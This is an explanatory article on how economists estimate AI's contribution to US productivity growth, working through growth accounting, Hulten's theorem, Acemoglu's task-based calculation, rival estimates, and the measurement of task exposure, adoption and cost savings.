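# Estimating how much AI adds to productivity growth: methods, ranges and what they imply for output per hour

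## What productivity growth measures and what an estimate must specify

Productivity is the amount an economy produces relative to its inputs, mainly people's working time and the equipment, buildings and software they use. According to *Productivity Growth* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, productivity growth usually matters more than anything else for how fast incomes rise in the long run.

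Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, economists have estimated that artificial intelligence will add anywhere from under 0.1 to more than 3 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. (A percentage point, or pp, measures the difference between two growth rates, so an increase from 1.5% to 2% a year is 0.5 pp.) Some of this spread reflects disagreement about what AI can do and how quickly firms will adopt it. Some of it arises because economists estimate different quantities, which are then compared as though they were the same.

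### Output per hour, capital and total factor productivity

Labour productivity, which is what most people mean by productivity, is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes it every quarter. *Productivity and Costs* (BLS, 2026) divides an index of real output by an index of hours worked, including those of the self-employed and unpaid family members. The headline figure usually covers the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms, government, nonprofit institutions and households. In 2025 that sector made up about 76% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces.

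Output per hour can rise without anyone finding a better way to do anything. Give a warehouse crew a second forklift and they will move more pallets in an hour. Economists call this capital deepening: a rise in the capital (machines, buildings, software) available per hour worked. To separate it from improvements in method they use total factor productivity, or TFP, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. Growth accounting is the arithmetic that splits output growth into these parts:

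output growth = TFP growth + capital share × growth of capital + labour share × growth of hours

The labour share is the fraction of national income paid to workers, about 0.6 in the United States by the usual convention, and the capital share is the rest. The shares serve as weights because of an assumption about markets. If firms compete, and pay for each input what a little more of it would add to output, then an input's share of income equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. Since the two shares add up to one, subtracting the growth of hours from both sides leaves the form that matters here:

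growth of output per hour = TFP growth + capital share × growth of capital per hour

*Backward Growth Accounting* (2025) gives an example in which output grows by 5% in a year, capital by 6% and labour by 1%, and the capital share is one third. Output per hour therefore grows by 4% and capital per hour by 5%. Capital deepening contributes a third of that 5%, or 1.67 percentage points, and TFP contributes the remaining 2.33. TFP thus accounts for 58% of the growth in output per hour but only 47% of the growth in output, so a claim that technology explains "half of growth" needs to specify which of the two it means.

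Statisticians can't observe TFP growth directly, so they calculate it as the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. This remainder includes the effects of everything else, such as new technology, better organisation, economies of scale, and the movement of workers and money towards more productive firms. It also includes measurement errors, so if statisticians undercount the growth of capital, their estimate of TFP growth will be too high.

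When BLS statisticians estimate TFP growth, they also subtract the contribution of labour composition, meaning changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output per hour in private nonfarm business grew by 2.0% a year between 1987 and 2025. Capital deepening contributed 0.9 pp, labour composition 0.3 pp and TFP 0.9 pp, which sum to 2.1 because of rounding. Capital per hour grew by 2.5% a year over the same period, which implies a weight on capital of about 0.36, close to the textbook third. The two-term identity above omits labour composition, so applying it to these data would give TFP growth of 1.1 or 1.2% a year, depending on rounding, rather than 0.9%. The difference would reflect changes in the workforce rather than in technology.

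### Three routes from AI to productivity

Economists often class AI as a general-purpose technology, one that is used across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further innovation, as steam, electricity and computing did. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026) find that AI appears to meet all three conditions. Adoption is high and growing, the core models are improving quickly, and other firms are building coding assistants, search tools and chips around those models. This matters for an estimate because most of the gain from a general-purpose technology arises outside the industry that makes it. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) compares AI with electricity, whose greatest benefits came from improvements in virtually every other industry.

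AI can raise productivity most directly by making existing tasks cheaper to do. If an insurance clerk with the same desk and computer settles claims in six hours that used to take eight, output stays the same while hours fall. The gain counts as growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

AI can also raise productivity through capital. Zeytoon-Nejad treats AI as ordinary capital, which firms create by investing and then use in production. Data centres, chips and software raise the amount of capital per hour, so they add to the second term of the identity even if TFP doesn't change. As a rough guide to the size of this effect, according to BLS figures, all information-processing equipment, from mainframes to medical instruments, contributed 0.5 pp a year to growth in output per hour during the 1990s and 0.2 pp a year between 2007 and 2019.

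AI can also raise productivity by speeding up research, which would bring better products and methods sooner everywhere, including in trades where nobody uses AI on the job. Carollo and colleagues point to AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, to the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and to the coding tools that now accelerate AI research itself. Gains from invention can continue, whereas lowering the cost of a task gives a one-time gain. Once every clerk has the tool, output per hour stays higher but the tool no longer makes it grow. As the Congressional Research Service analysts explain, only repeated improvement raises the growth rate permanently, and faster research is the obvious source.

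It is hard to say how much it would add. BLS statisticians attribute about 0.2 pp of yearly TFP growth from 1987 to 2024 to research and development, beyond what the firms doing the research earn from it. Doubling that contribution would add only another 0.2 pp a year. But the estimate is based on past spending by human researchers, so it may be a poor guide to what happens when research gets cheaper.

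### The choices an estimator must state first

These routes feed one another, so the choice of measure matters. For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), researchers had the company's AI model, Claude, estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI, then scaled the savings up to the whole US economy. They arrived at gains of 1.8% a year in output per hour and about 1.1% a year in TFP. Both figures come from the same calculation. The 0.7-point difference reflects the extra capital that the researchers assume firms will install once AI has made work more productive. Comparing the 1.8% with another economist's TFP figure therefore mixes two measures, and adding a separate allowance for AI investment to it counts the same capital twice. The two measures can also diverge in the national statistics. The San Francisco Fed's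 *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* reported that output per hour had lately grown solidly while TFP had grown only modestly.

GDP growth is roughly the growth of output per hour plus the growth of hours worked. In the BLS figures for nonfarm business since late 2019, for example, output grew by 2.5% a year, output per hour by 2.1% and hours by 0.4%. If firms use AI to cut staff and those people do not find other work, output per hour can jump while GDP hardly changes. A boom in building data centres raises GDP while the money is being spent, whether or not they later raise productivity. An extra 1 pp of productivity growth in nonfarm business adds only about 0.76 pp for the whole economy if the remaining sectors gain nothing.

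An estimate also needs a unit of time, and here the damage from a slip is largest. The economist Daron Acemoglu puts AI's contribution to TFP at no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is a total, and it comes to about 0.066 pp a year. Suppose a reader takes it for 0.66 pp a year. Start with $100 of output per hour, let it grow by 2% a year without AI, and leave capital per hour on its old path, so that any extra TFP passes straight into output per hour. After ten years the figures are:

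| Case | Output per hour after ten years | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $121.90 | – |
| AI adds 0.66% in total | $122.70 | $0.80 |
| AI adds 0.66 pp every year | $130.02 | $8.12 |

Reading a ten-year total as a yearly rate makes AI's effect look ten times larger. The mistake is easy to make because writers often mix the two units. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's estimates of both effects in a single sentence, with the effect on GDP as a total of 1.1 to 1.6% over ten years and the effect on productivity as a yearly rate of roughly 0.05%. A reader who assumes the second figure also covers ten years will understate the effect on productivity by a factor of ten.

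The Congressional Research Service briefing cites 1.5 pp from Goldman Sachs, 1.1% from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and 0.53% from an unnamed study, all within a few lines. The Goldman Sachs figure is a yearly addition to growth in output per hour, assuming wide adoption over ten years, and it would raise the level of output per hour by about 16% by the end of the decade. The 0.53% is the total gain in TFP over ten years. The two ten-year gains differ by a factor of about thirty, and the difference between TFP and output per hour explains only a little of that gap.

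The St. Louis figure also differs because it estimates how much generative AI already adds to output per hour, based on the time that workers save when they use it. It should therefore agree with current statistics, or there should be a reason why it does not, perhaps that workers keep some of the saved time for themselves. A forecast for 2035 cannot yet be checked this way. Present estimates and forecasts can differ widely and both be right. Carollo and colleagues, for example, judge AI's effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far but think it likely to become large and persistent. A third kind of figure is the conditional calculation, such as the 1.8% from Anthropic's researchers. They say it is not a prediction, but shows what would follow if the whole economy took up AI within ten years.

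Their calculation also holds AI fixed at the models of 2025. This is defensible because it keeps guesses about future systems out of the arithmetic, but the figure goes out of date quickly. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make models three times as efficient every year. Because models keep improving, the Anthropic researchers suggest that their result could be an approximate lower bound. That seems too strong, because they also assume universal adoption and leave out the time people spend checking and finishing Claude's work after the conversation ends, and both push the figure up. Since the errors run in both directions, the 1.8% is better read as an estimate for one generation of models than as a lower bound for the next. Anyone who allows for better models has to say how much better and by when, and should show that result separately.

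An estimate must also specify how fast productivity would have grown without AI. Adding the AI estimate to a recent growth rate can overstate total growth, and the Anthropic researchers do something like this when they describe 1.8% as a doubling of the recent rate. Past growth already includes the gains from a series of new technologies, each of which took over as the gains from an earlier one ran out. It also includes the gains from older forms of AI, which firms have used for decades. If AI now draws engineers and investment away from other improvements, part of its contribution replaces growth that would have happened anyway. Suppose productivity would grow 1.5% a year without AI, and AI contributes 1.0 pp. Adding the two gives 2.5%, but if AI displaces 0.4 pp of other progress, growth is 2.1%. That is the average of the past eight decades, so the total would not look unusual. Economists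 have no agreed way to measure this displacement, so an estimate should at least state its baseline and whether the AI figure is gross or net of what it replaces. Percentage points are safer than multiples, because the same 1.8 pp is a doubling on one baseline and less than that on another.

### The long-run record as a yardstick

Output per hour in US nonfarm business has grown by 2.1% a year since 1947, according to the BLS release of September 2026. At that rate it doubles in about 33 years; with one more percentage point it would double in 23. The average hides long swings, which the BLS figures for private nonfarm business break into their sources:

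| Period | Output per hour, % a year | Capital deepening, pp | Labour composition, pp | TFP, pp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1987–2025 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

According to the Congressional Research Service, TFP growth fell from 1.4% a year in 1950–1999 to 0.9% in 2000–2024, while growth in output per hour fell only from 2.2% to 2.0%. An estimate of AI's effect on TFP is therefore best compared with the 0.9% rate, and an estimate of its effect on output per hour with the 2.0% rate. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.066 percentage points a year would increase the TFP growth rate by about one-fourteenth.

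The larger estimates are best compared with the computer and internet boom, the strongest period of productivity growth in recent memory. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* reports that output per hour in the business sector grew by 3.3% a year from 1996 to 2004 and by 1.5% from 2005 to 2022. The difference is 1.8 pp, the same as Anthropic's figure for AI. An estimate of that size therefore implies a rise in growth as large as the boom's, sustained for a whole decade, on top of whatever growth would have come without AI. Estimates above 3 pp a year would push growth in output per hour above 5%, well beyond any of these period averages.

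## The basic calculation, tasks affected times cost saved

Acemoglu reaches his total of 0.66% over ten years by multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI will affect by the proportion of its cost that AI will save. If AI cut the cost of 5% of all work by 10%, the economy would become 0.5% more productive. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, call this approach task accounting and note that most recent forecasts rely on it, though the answers differ widely.

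### Hulten's theorem

The justification is a theorem from the 1970s. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, proved that a small productivity gain in one activity raises aggregate TFP by the gain times that activity's sales relative to GDP. With many activities improving at once, the contributions add up:

growth of aggregate TFP = sum over all producers of (producer's sales ÷ GDP) × growth of producer's TFP

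Economists call each producer's ratio of sales to GDP its Domar weight. Oil is the usual example. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, puts energy sales at around 2% of GDP in normal times, so if oil producers became 1% less efficient, total output would fall by about 0.02%. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) considers a technology that accounts for a fifth of all spending and becomes 10% less productive. By the theorem, GDP would fall by 2%. Solving the whole model gives a fall of 2.2%.

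For a small efficiency gain in a competitive economy, the effect on TFP depends on the size of the gain and the producer's sales relative to GDP, not on other factors such as how easily customers can find substitutes or how quickly workers can change jobs. In EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021), Baqaee points out that Walmart and the entire US electricity industry have about the same sales, roughly 3% of GDP. By the theorem, a 1% efficiency gain in either would therefore add about 0.03% to TFP.

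To see why, suppose first that every worker and machine stays where it is. An activity that becomes 1% more efficient then produces 1% more, and at current prices the extra output is worth 1% of the activity's sales. Letting people and machines move to where they are most useful adds almost nothing further. In a competitive economy, an extra hour of work already adds the same value everywhere, because firms that could get more from it would have bid for it. Moving a few hours from one job to another therefore loses about as much as it gains. Mukoyama (2021), in *Hulten's Theorem*, proves this with the envelope theorem, a result from calculus which implies that small adjustments to choices that are already optimal have almost no effect on the total.

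The weights usually add up to more than one, because they compare sales with GDP, and GDP leaves out what firms sell to one another. A steelmaker that becomes more efficient can supply more steel to carmakers, who can then make more cars, so the total gain is larger than the steelmaker's own. The percentage saved has to match the amount it is multiplied by. Suppose a law firm sells $100 of advice, and spends $40 of that on bought-in services and $60 on its own staff and offices. If AI cuts the $60 by 10%, the firm saves $6, which is 6% of its sales. Multiplying sales by 6% or the firm's own costs by 10% gives the correct $6. Multiplying sales by 10% gives $10, which is too much, because AI didn't cut the cost of the bought-in services.

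### When the theorem holds

Hulten assumes that every market is competitive, so that nobody can push prices up or down, and that each industry has constant returns to scale, so that doubling its inputs doubles its output. Real economies have taxes, monopolies and firms that cannot borrow, so an hour of work may add more value in one firm than in another, and moving it changes total output. In his 2021 essay, Baqaee reports that shifts of resources between firms account for about half of the growth in US TFP between 1997 and 2014, when he treats markups (the gap between a firm's prices and its costs) as the distortion. High-markup firms had been smaller than was best for society, and they grew. TFP will rise by more than the theorem predicts if AI helps such firms expand, and by less if it draws workers away from them, but task data can't show which will happen.

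The theorem also depends on firms adjusting smoothly, but new suppliers appear and old ones close. Baqaee estimates that in Belgium this turnover could explain around half of productivity growth from 2002 to 2018. In a perfectly competitive economy it would have no such effect. A wave of new firms selling AI tools might bring similar gains, on top of the savings that a task calculation counts.

The result is exact only for small changes, because a large change alters how much people spend on each activity, and therefore the weights. The section on bottlenecks discusses how much this matters for AI. The theorem also holds hours and capital fixed, so it gives the change in TFP, not in output per hour.

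The theorem still gives a sensible starting figure and a list of reasons why the true figure might differ. But the departures from it that Baqaee measures are large compared with the effects some economists predict for AI, so an estimate of 0.66% over a decade can't be accurate to the second decimal place.

### From industries to tasks

AI improves some tasks in an industry more than others. In a hospital, for example, it speeds up drafting letters but does little for changing dressings. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, therefore describes the economy as a collection of tasks, each done by people, machines or both, and applies the theorem to tasks instead of industries. A task's weight is the share of GDP paid to the labour and capital that perform it. These weights add up to one, so there is no extra gain from firms selling to each other.

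The productivity gain in a task is the proportion of its cost that AI removes. Tasks that AI doesn't affect contribute nothing, so the sum reduces to the share of GDP in affected tasks times the average saving on them. Estimators then split the affected share into the tasks AI could help with and the fraction of those on which firms will use it:

TFP gain over the period = exposure × adoption share × task saving

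Exposure is the share of tasks, weighted by wages, that AI could speed up or take over. The adoption share is the fraction of exposed tasks for which AI is used, or would be profitable to use, within the period. The task saving is the proportion of a task's time or cost that AI removes. The next section discusses how economists measure each of these.

The saving has to be a proportion of the old cost, but studies often report the increase in a worker's output per hour instead. A worker who produces 27% more per hour needs 21% less time for the same work, since 1 ÷ 1.27 is about 0.79. The two percentages are nearly equal for small gains, but the difference becomes large as gains grow. Output per hour can rise by more than 100%, which is the most a saving can ever be.

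The cost saving should be an average over the tasks on which firms actually use AI. An average over all exposed tasks will usually be too low, because firms would probably adopt AI first where it saves the most. For example, if AI saves 40% on one exposed task and 10% on another of equal size, the average saving is 25%. If firms use AI for half of the exposed work, the formula gives 50% × 25%, or 12.5% of the cost of that work. But if they use it only on the task where it saves 40%, the true gain is 50% × 40%, or 20%. An average from experiments on tasks that suit AI especially well may be too high.

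### Acemoglu's estimate, line by line

Acemoglu uses figures for the United States and a horizon of ten years. His calculation goes as follows:

| Step | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labour tasks exposed to AI, weighted by wages | | 19.9% |
| Tasks on which AI pays within ten years | 19.9% × 23% | 4.6% |
| Labour cost that AI saves on those tasks | | 27% |
| The same saving as a share of total cost | 27% × 0.53 | 14.4% |
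| TFP gain over ten years | 4.6% × 14.4% | 0.66% |

The exposure figure comes from ratings of whether a language model, alone or with extra software, could at least halve the time a task takes. The 23% is other researchers' estimate for computer vision, which Acemoglu assumes carries over to language models. The 27% is an average from early experiments in which workers used AI.

In Acemoglu's calculation, a 27% saving in labour costs becomes a 14.4% saving in total costs because he assumes that AI saves only labour, and the exposed tasks also use buildings and equipment. The two percentages imply that labour makes up about 53% of these tasks' cost. In an economy that produces $100, the affected tasks cost $4.58, of which $2.44 is labour. AI saves 27% of that labour cost, or 66 cents, which is a gain of 0.66%. With the usual economy-wide labour share of 0.6, the gain would be 0.74%.

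Doubling any input to this calculation doubles the result. If firms used AI on every exposed task, the ten-year gain would be 2.9%, or about 0.29 pp a year. If AI did the labour in the affected 4.6% of tasks at no cost, the gain would be 2.4%. So with Acemoglu's exposure figure and his treatment of costs, neither change would add close to a percentage point a year. Economists who forecast that much must assume that AI affects a much wider range of work, count savings differently, or include gains that don't come from cheaper tasks.

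Acemoglu then argues that even 0.66% is probably too high. The experiments behind the 27% tested AI on what he calls easy-to-learn tasks. In hard-to-learn tasks the right decision depends on many details of the situation, and there is no objective measure of success from which a system (or a person) can learn. Writing code that has to pass a set of tests is closer to the easy end, and deciding whether to settle a lawsuit is closer to the hard end. He judges that at most 73% of the affected tasks are easy to learn, and assumes that AI saves a quarter as much on the rest:

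0.66% × (73% + 27% × ¼) = 0.53%

This refinement has a limited effect on the estimate, which would still be 0.48% if AI saved nothing on the hard tasks. The one-quarter figure is an assumption that reflects a judgement about early systems. If AI has since become good enough at judgement-heavy work to save as much on hard tasks as on easy ones, the estimate would only return to 0.66%. The adoption share matters far more, since raising it from 23% to 46% would double the gain.

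### The same formula with other inputs

Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, use the same method and get a larger number. Bontadini and colleagues summarise the OECD calculation roughly as 30% of tasks exposed, 20% of those profitably automated, and a 30% cost improvement, all spread over ten years:

0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 10 = 0.0018, or 0.18 pp a year

That is 2.7 times Acemoglu's 0.066 pp. The OECD's exposure is about one and a half times his and its adoption share is slightly lower, so together these explain only a factor of 1.3. The rest comes from the cost saving, which is 30% in the OECD's estimate and 14.4% in Acemoglu's. The measured effects behind these savings are almost the same, 30% and 27%, but Acemoglu multiplies his by labour's share of the cost and the OECD economists don't.

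Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, count the whole gain as TFP because a worker who finishes a task sooner also uses a computer and an office for less time. This seems more accurate for AI tools that help people work faster, at least once firms have had time to give up the office space they no longer need. It is less convincing where AI replaces a worker altogether, since the machines that do the work are also capital that must be paid for. Some costs, such as annual licence fees, also don't fall when tasks take less time. An estimator could reasonably count all of the gain or only part of it, but should say which. With Acemoglu's own inputs, counting the whole gain would raise his ten-year estimate from 0.66% to 1.24%.

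The 0.18 pp figure comes from a simplified version of a larger model. *Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) reports main scenarios in which AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 pp a year to US TFP growth. It starts from the direct gain in each industry, adds the benefit to industries that buy cheaper inputs, and subtracts a loss from industries with slow productivity growth taking up a larger share of GDP. Most of the range reflects different assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI and how widely it applies. The benefit to buying industries corresponds to Hulten's weights adding up to more than one, so it should be counted only if the saving applies to an industry's whole cost, including what it buys from others.

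*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) shows how far the same formula can stretch. The study measured how long people took over consulting, data-analysis and management tasks with AI models of different ages, and found that each year of progress in the best models cut the time by 8%. Extending this trend for ten years gives an average productivity effect of 175.1%. The paper then combines this with the same 19.9% exposure that Acemoglu uses and a labour share of 0.57:

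0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 19.9%

The result is thirty times Acemoglu's total, and it equals the exposure share only by coincidence. A factor of more than four comes from leaving out the adoption share, which assumes that everyone uses AI on every exposed task. Most of the rest comes from using 175.1% where Acemoglu uses 27%.

The 175.1% is a gain in productivity, not a saving in cost. Someone whose output per hour rises by 175.1% needs only 36% of the original time for the same work, a saving of 64%. Using 64% in the formula reduces the total from 19.9% to 7.2%. The exposed labour is only 11.3% of GDP in this calculation, so a saving of 19.9% of GDP would exceed the entire cost of the work. The true gain could be more than 7.2%, because people would buy more of whatever AI made cheaper. The later discussion of bottlenecks covers how much that might add. The theorem is about small changes, so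 applying it to large ones needs care.

We can use the trend to test Acemoglu's assumption that savings stay fixed for a decade. Suppose that AI saves 27% of the time today and that the remaining time shrinks by 8% a year. After ten years the tasks take 32% of the original time, so the saving has grown to 68%. With his other inputs unchanged, the TFP gain over the decade is then 1.7% instead of 0.66%, which is much larger but still less than 0.2 pp a year. Adoption would rise as well, since AI that saves more will be profitable to use on more tasks, and better models can do tasks that the early ratings left out. It is therefore probably a mistake to update the saving without updating the other two inputs.

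### What the calculation leaves out

Acemoglu describes four ways in which AI could change production: taking over tasks that people do, helping people do their tasks better, improving tasks that machines already do, and creating new tasks. The 0.66% covers only the first two. He sets aside the other two and the possibility that AI speeds up science. Critics object that these omitted channels are the largest. If they are right, "no more than 0.66%" is an upper limit on the savings from existing labour tasks, not on AI's total effect.

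AI may improve tasks that machines already do. A bank's fraud-detection software may catch more fraud on the same computers, or a factory may replace expensive inspection equipment with a cheap camera and a good model. Acemoglu leaves out these gains on the grounds that generative AI affects very different tasks from those that robots and earlier software automated. That fairly describes chatbots, but engineers use the same underlying technology, the transformer, in robots, self-driving cars and fraud detection, so the tasks are much less separate than he assumes.

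Hulten's theorem also applies to these gains, since it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine performs the activity. Capital receives about 40% of US income. If AI made the existing capital stock just 2% more efficient by the end of the decade, TFP would rise by 0.8%, more than Acemoglu's entire estimate. Nobody has good evidence for the 2%, and the true figure could be zero or several times larger.

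Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a task model to split past US growth into its sources and find that TFP growth came mainly from improvements in machines. Within tasks, the productivity of capital grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour, though an earlier draft put the gap at 5 points and they warn that the numbers may change again. When machines improve gradually, a firm switches a task from people to machines at the point where the two cost the same, so Jones and Tonetti conclude that the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machines now doing the task improve quickly.

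AI doesn't fit this account perfectly. Capable language models arrived abruptly, so firms can save money as soon as they adopt them, and this is the saving that Acemoglu measures. He doesn't include the gains from later improvements in the machines. If machines took over all of his 4.6% of tasks at the start of the decade and then improved by 3% a year relative to people, the further gain would be roughly 1.0% over the ten years, or about half that if firms switched at a steady pace. This estimate applies only where AI takes over a task completely, because when AI assists a worker, the worker's time remains part of the cost.

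Acemoglu accepts his critics' main premise about new tasks, writing that they could affect productivity and wages more than cost savings in existing tasks. Computers, for example, created the job of programming, which no list of tasks from 1940 would have included. But he worries that some new tasks will be harmful, such as designing algorithms that manipulate people online. Using studies of social media, he calculates that such tasks could raise GDP by 2% while lowering people's welfare by 0.72%.

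The risk that AI's new tasks will be harmful is a serious concern about welfare, but it is a weak reason for leaving new tasks out of a productivity estimate. Statisticians value output at what buyers pay for it, whether or not it does anyone good, so manipulative advertising would raise measured output per hour. The harms of social media are also weak evidence about what AI will lead people to do. A better reason for the omission is that nobody knows how to forecast jobs that don't exist yet. Estimators who leave out new tasks for that reason should describe the result as incomplete, not as an upper bound.

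Acemoglu excludes science because he thinks AI is unlikely to produce large scientific advances within his ten-year horizon. That already looks too cautious, given the results in biology and mathematics that Federal Reserve economists cite. His forecast is more plausible for productivity, because a new drug needs years of trials and a new material needs factories, so a discovery in 2030 may add little to output by 2034. The delay is shortest in software, where firms can start using a better method almost at once.

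Even a modest speedup in research would outweigh the cost savings, though. In official figures, research and development contributes 0.2 pp a year to productivity growth. If AI raised that contribution by a third, it would add about as much each year as Acemoglu's entire estimate of 0.066 pp. Whether AI will do so within ten years is perhaps the biggest disagreement between him and those who expect much larger effects.

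Bontadini and colleagues build their estimate around this channel. They treat AI as a technology that makes it cheaper to produce knowledge, including software, designs, marketing and scientific research, and conclude that it could add as much as 1 percentage point a year to growth in US output per hour. Because that figure includes growth in capital, it is not directly comparable with Acemoglu's TFP estimate, and adding the two would count some gains twice. The broad exposure ratings include tasks that AI could speed up only once somebody has written additional software. Statisticians class software as capital, so Bontadini and colleagues interpret this part of the gain as capital deepening. If a clerk works faster because of a new program, the gain would then appear in both estimates, once as time saved and once as the return on the program.

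## Choosing values for exposure, adoption and task savings

The basic calculation has three inputs, and its result is proportional to each. Researchers have measured all three many times, and some results differ by a factor of three or more. The measurements also come from different years and from AI models of very different ability, so an exposure figure from one study may not be compatible with a task savings figure from another.

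### Exposure

Most published estimates take their exposure figure from one paper. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, worked through O*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations down into 19,265 tasks. Human raters, and separately the model GPT-4, judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs, without a drop in quality that the recipient would notice or care about. A task got the label E1 if a model could do this on its own, through a chat window. It got E2 if the model could do so only once somebody had built extra software on top of it, and E0 otherwise. The average over all tasks depends on how the two positive labels count:

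| Measure | What it counts | Human raters | GPT-4 as rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | E1 | 15% | 14% |
| Middle measure | E1 plus half of E2 | 31% | 35% |
| AI with added software | E1 plus E2 | 47% | 56% |

Acemoglu's wage-weighted figure of 19.9% lies between the first two rows. Replacing it with the human raters' figures and keeping his other inputs gives a ten-year TFP gain of 0.5%, 1.0% or 1.6%. These results are approximate because the averages in the table don't weight tasks by pay, and better-paid jobs tend to be more exposed.

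The choice between AI alone and AI with added software matters even more for whole jobs. In the later published version of *GPTs are GPTs*, AI alone could affect more than half the tasks in only 1.8% of jobs. With software that exists or is likely to be developed, the share is just over 46%. Eloundou and colleagues give E2 tasks half weight in the middle measure because somebody has to pay for the software. Multiplying the middle measure by an adoption share based on costs therefore counts at least part of the software's cost twice. Starting from the full 47% and using the adoption share to account for uncertainty about cost is cleaner.

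The 50% threshold causes a different problem. A task counts as exposed only if AI could halve its time, yet Acemoglu multiplies the exposed share by a labour saving of 27%. Eloundou and colleagues set a high threshold partly because they guessed that real savings would fall short of the ratings. But the threshold also excludes tasks on which AI saves, say, a third of the time. If AI saved 30% of the time on tasks labelled E0 that make up a further 20% of work, including them at the same adoption share would more than double Acemoglu's total.

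The ratings are also less reliable than their wide use suggests. The human raters were the researchers and contractors experienced in reviewing AI output, and few of them had first-hand knowledge of the occupations. On the middle measure they agreed with GPT-4 about 66% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with itself only 76% of the time when the instructions were reworded. The ratings describe the chat models of early 2023. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a rerun of the same rubric by Yin and co-authors, who used ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 as raters. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between the three. In the basic calculation, a difference of that size would turn an estimate of 0.5% into 1.8%.

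*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used a different rubric and got steadier averages. Three newer models scored the same 17,951 tasks, with means of 29, 30 and 34 out of 100. The scores correlated at more than 0.9 with the middle measure from 2023, but the correlation fell to about 0.4 among the tasks that each model had not ruled out as physical work. Raters seem to agree on which work is physical but disagree about desk work, where accurate scores matter most for estimating AI's effect.

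Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, tried to make the ratings more reliable. Changing one setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, altered the label on more than 20% of tasks. When they gave the models news reports and research abstracts about what AI can do, fewer than 1.6% of labels changed. Human and AI judges preferred the evidence-based label in over 72% of disagreements, and the new scores were closer to how people use Claude. The comparison with Claude use is weak support because people use AI for less than it can do. A capability rating that matched current use would therefore be too low. The labels could also be stable but wrong.

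The most direct test is to give AI the work and grade the result. The Remote Labor Index does this with real freelance projects, measuring how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. According to Lund and colleagues, the best agents managed 2.5% when the index came out in 2025. This measure is narrower than exposure, because the agent has to finish the whole project without help, and a 2025 score goes out of date as models improve. Lund and colleagues also report that the best models now score about 26% higher than GPT-4 did on a separate index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI, so exposure ratings from 2023 are probably too low. Mouchel and colleagues note that a general-purpose agent may now be able to do tasks that once needed custom software. For an estimate made in late 2026, the 47% looks like a better starting point than the 15%.

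Converting task ratings into a share of pay requires an assumption about how much time each task takes. Eloundou and colleagues gave an occupation's "core" tasks twice the weight of its other tasks. Anthropic (2026) shows how much this assumption can matter. People use Claude for only two of the nine tasks that O*NET lists for data entry workers, but one of those two is reading and entering data from documents, which fills most of the working day. Counting tasks would therefore put their exposure at 22%, which is far too low. Counting tasks would overstate exposure for microbiologists, because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the laboratory work that takes up most of their time.

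Workers' own estimates offer a rough check. In a survey that Anthropic launched in April 2026, about 9,700 Claude users estimated the share of their tasks that AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates were lower than the theoretical ratings for their occupations but higher than the share of tasks for which people actually use Claude. The sample leans heavily towards AI's keenest users, with 30% working in computing and mathematics, against 4% of US employees. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share about ten percentage points lower than beginners did. They may see difficulties that raters miss, but they may also have tried fewer tasks with AI.

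### Adoption

Acemoglu's adoption share of 23% comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), which compared the cost of automating computer vision tasks (those that involve interpreting images) with the wages saved. *The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings summary of this research, reports that 80% of vision tasks could technically be automated, but only 23%, measured by pay, are worth automating. The difference comes mainly from the cost of adapting a system to one firm's needs.

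An invented example shows why that cost matters so much. A factory employs ten inspectors at $50,000 each, and they spend 5% of their time checking parts by eye, which costs $25,000 a year. A custom vision system costs $100,000, lasts five years and needs $10,000 a year to run, or $30,000 a year in all, so the factory keeps its inspectors. If a supplier could spread the $100,000 across a hundred such factories, each would pay about $10,200 a year and all of them would buy the system.

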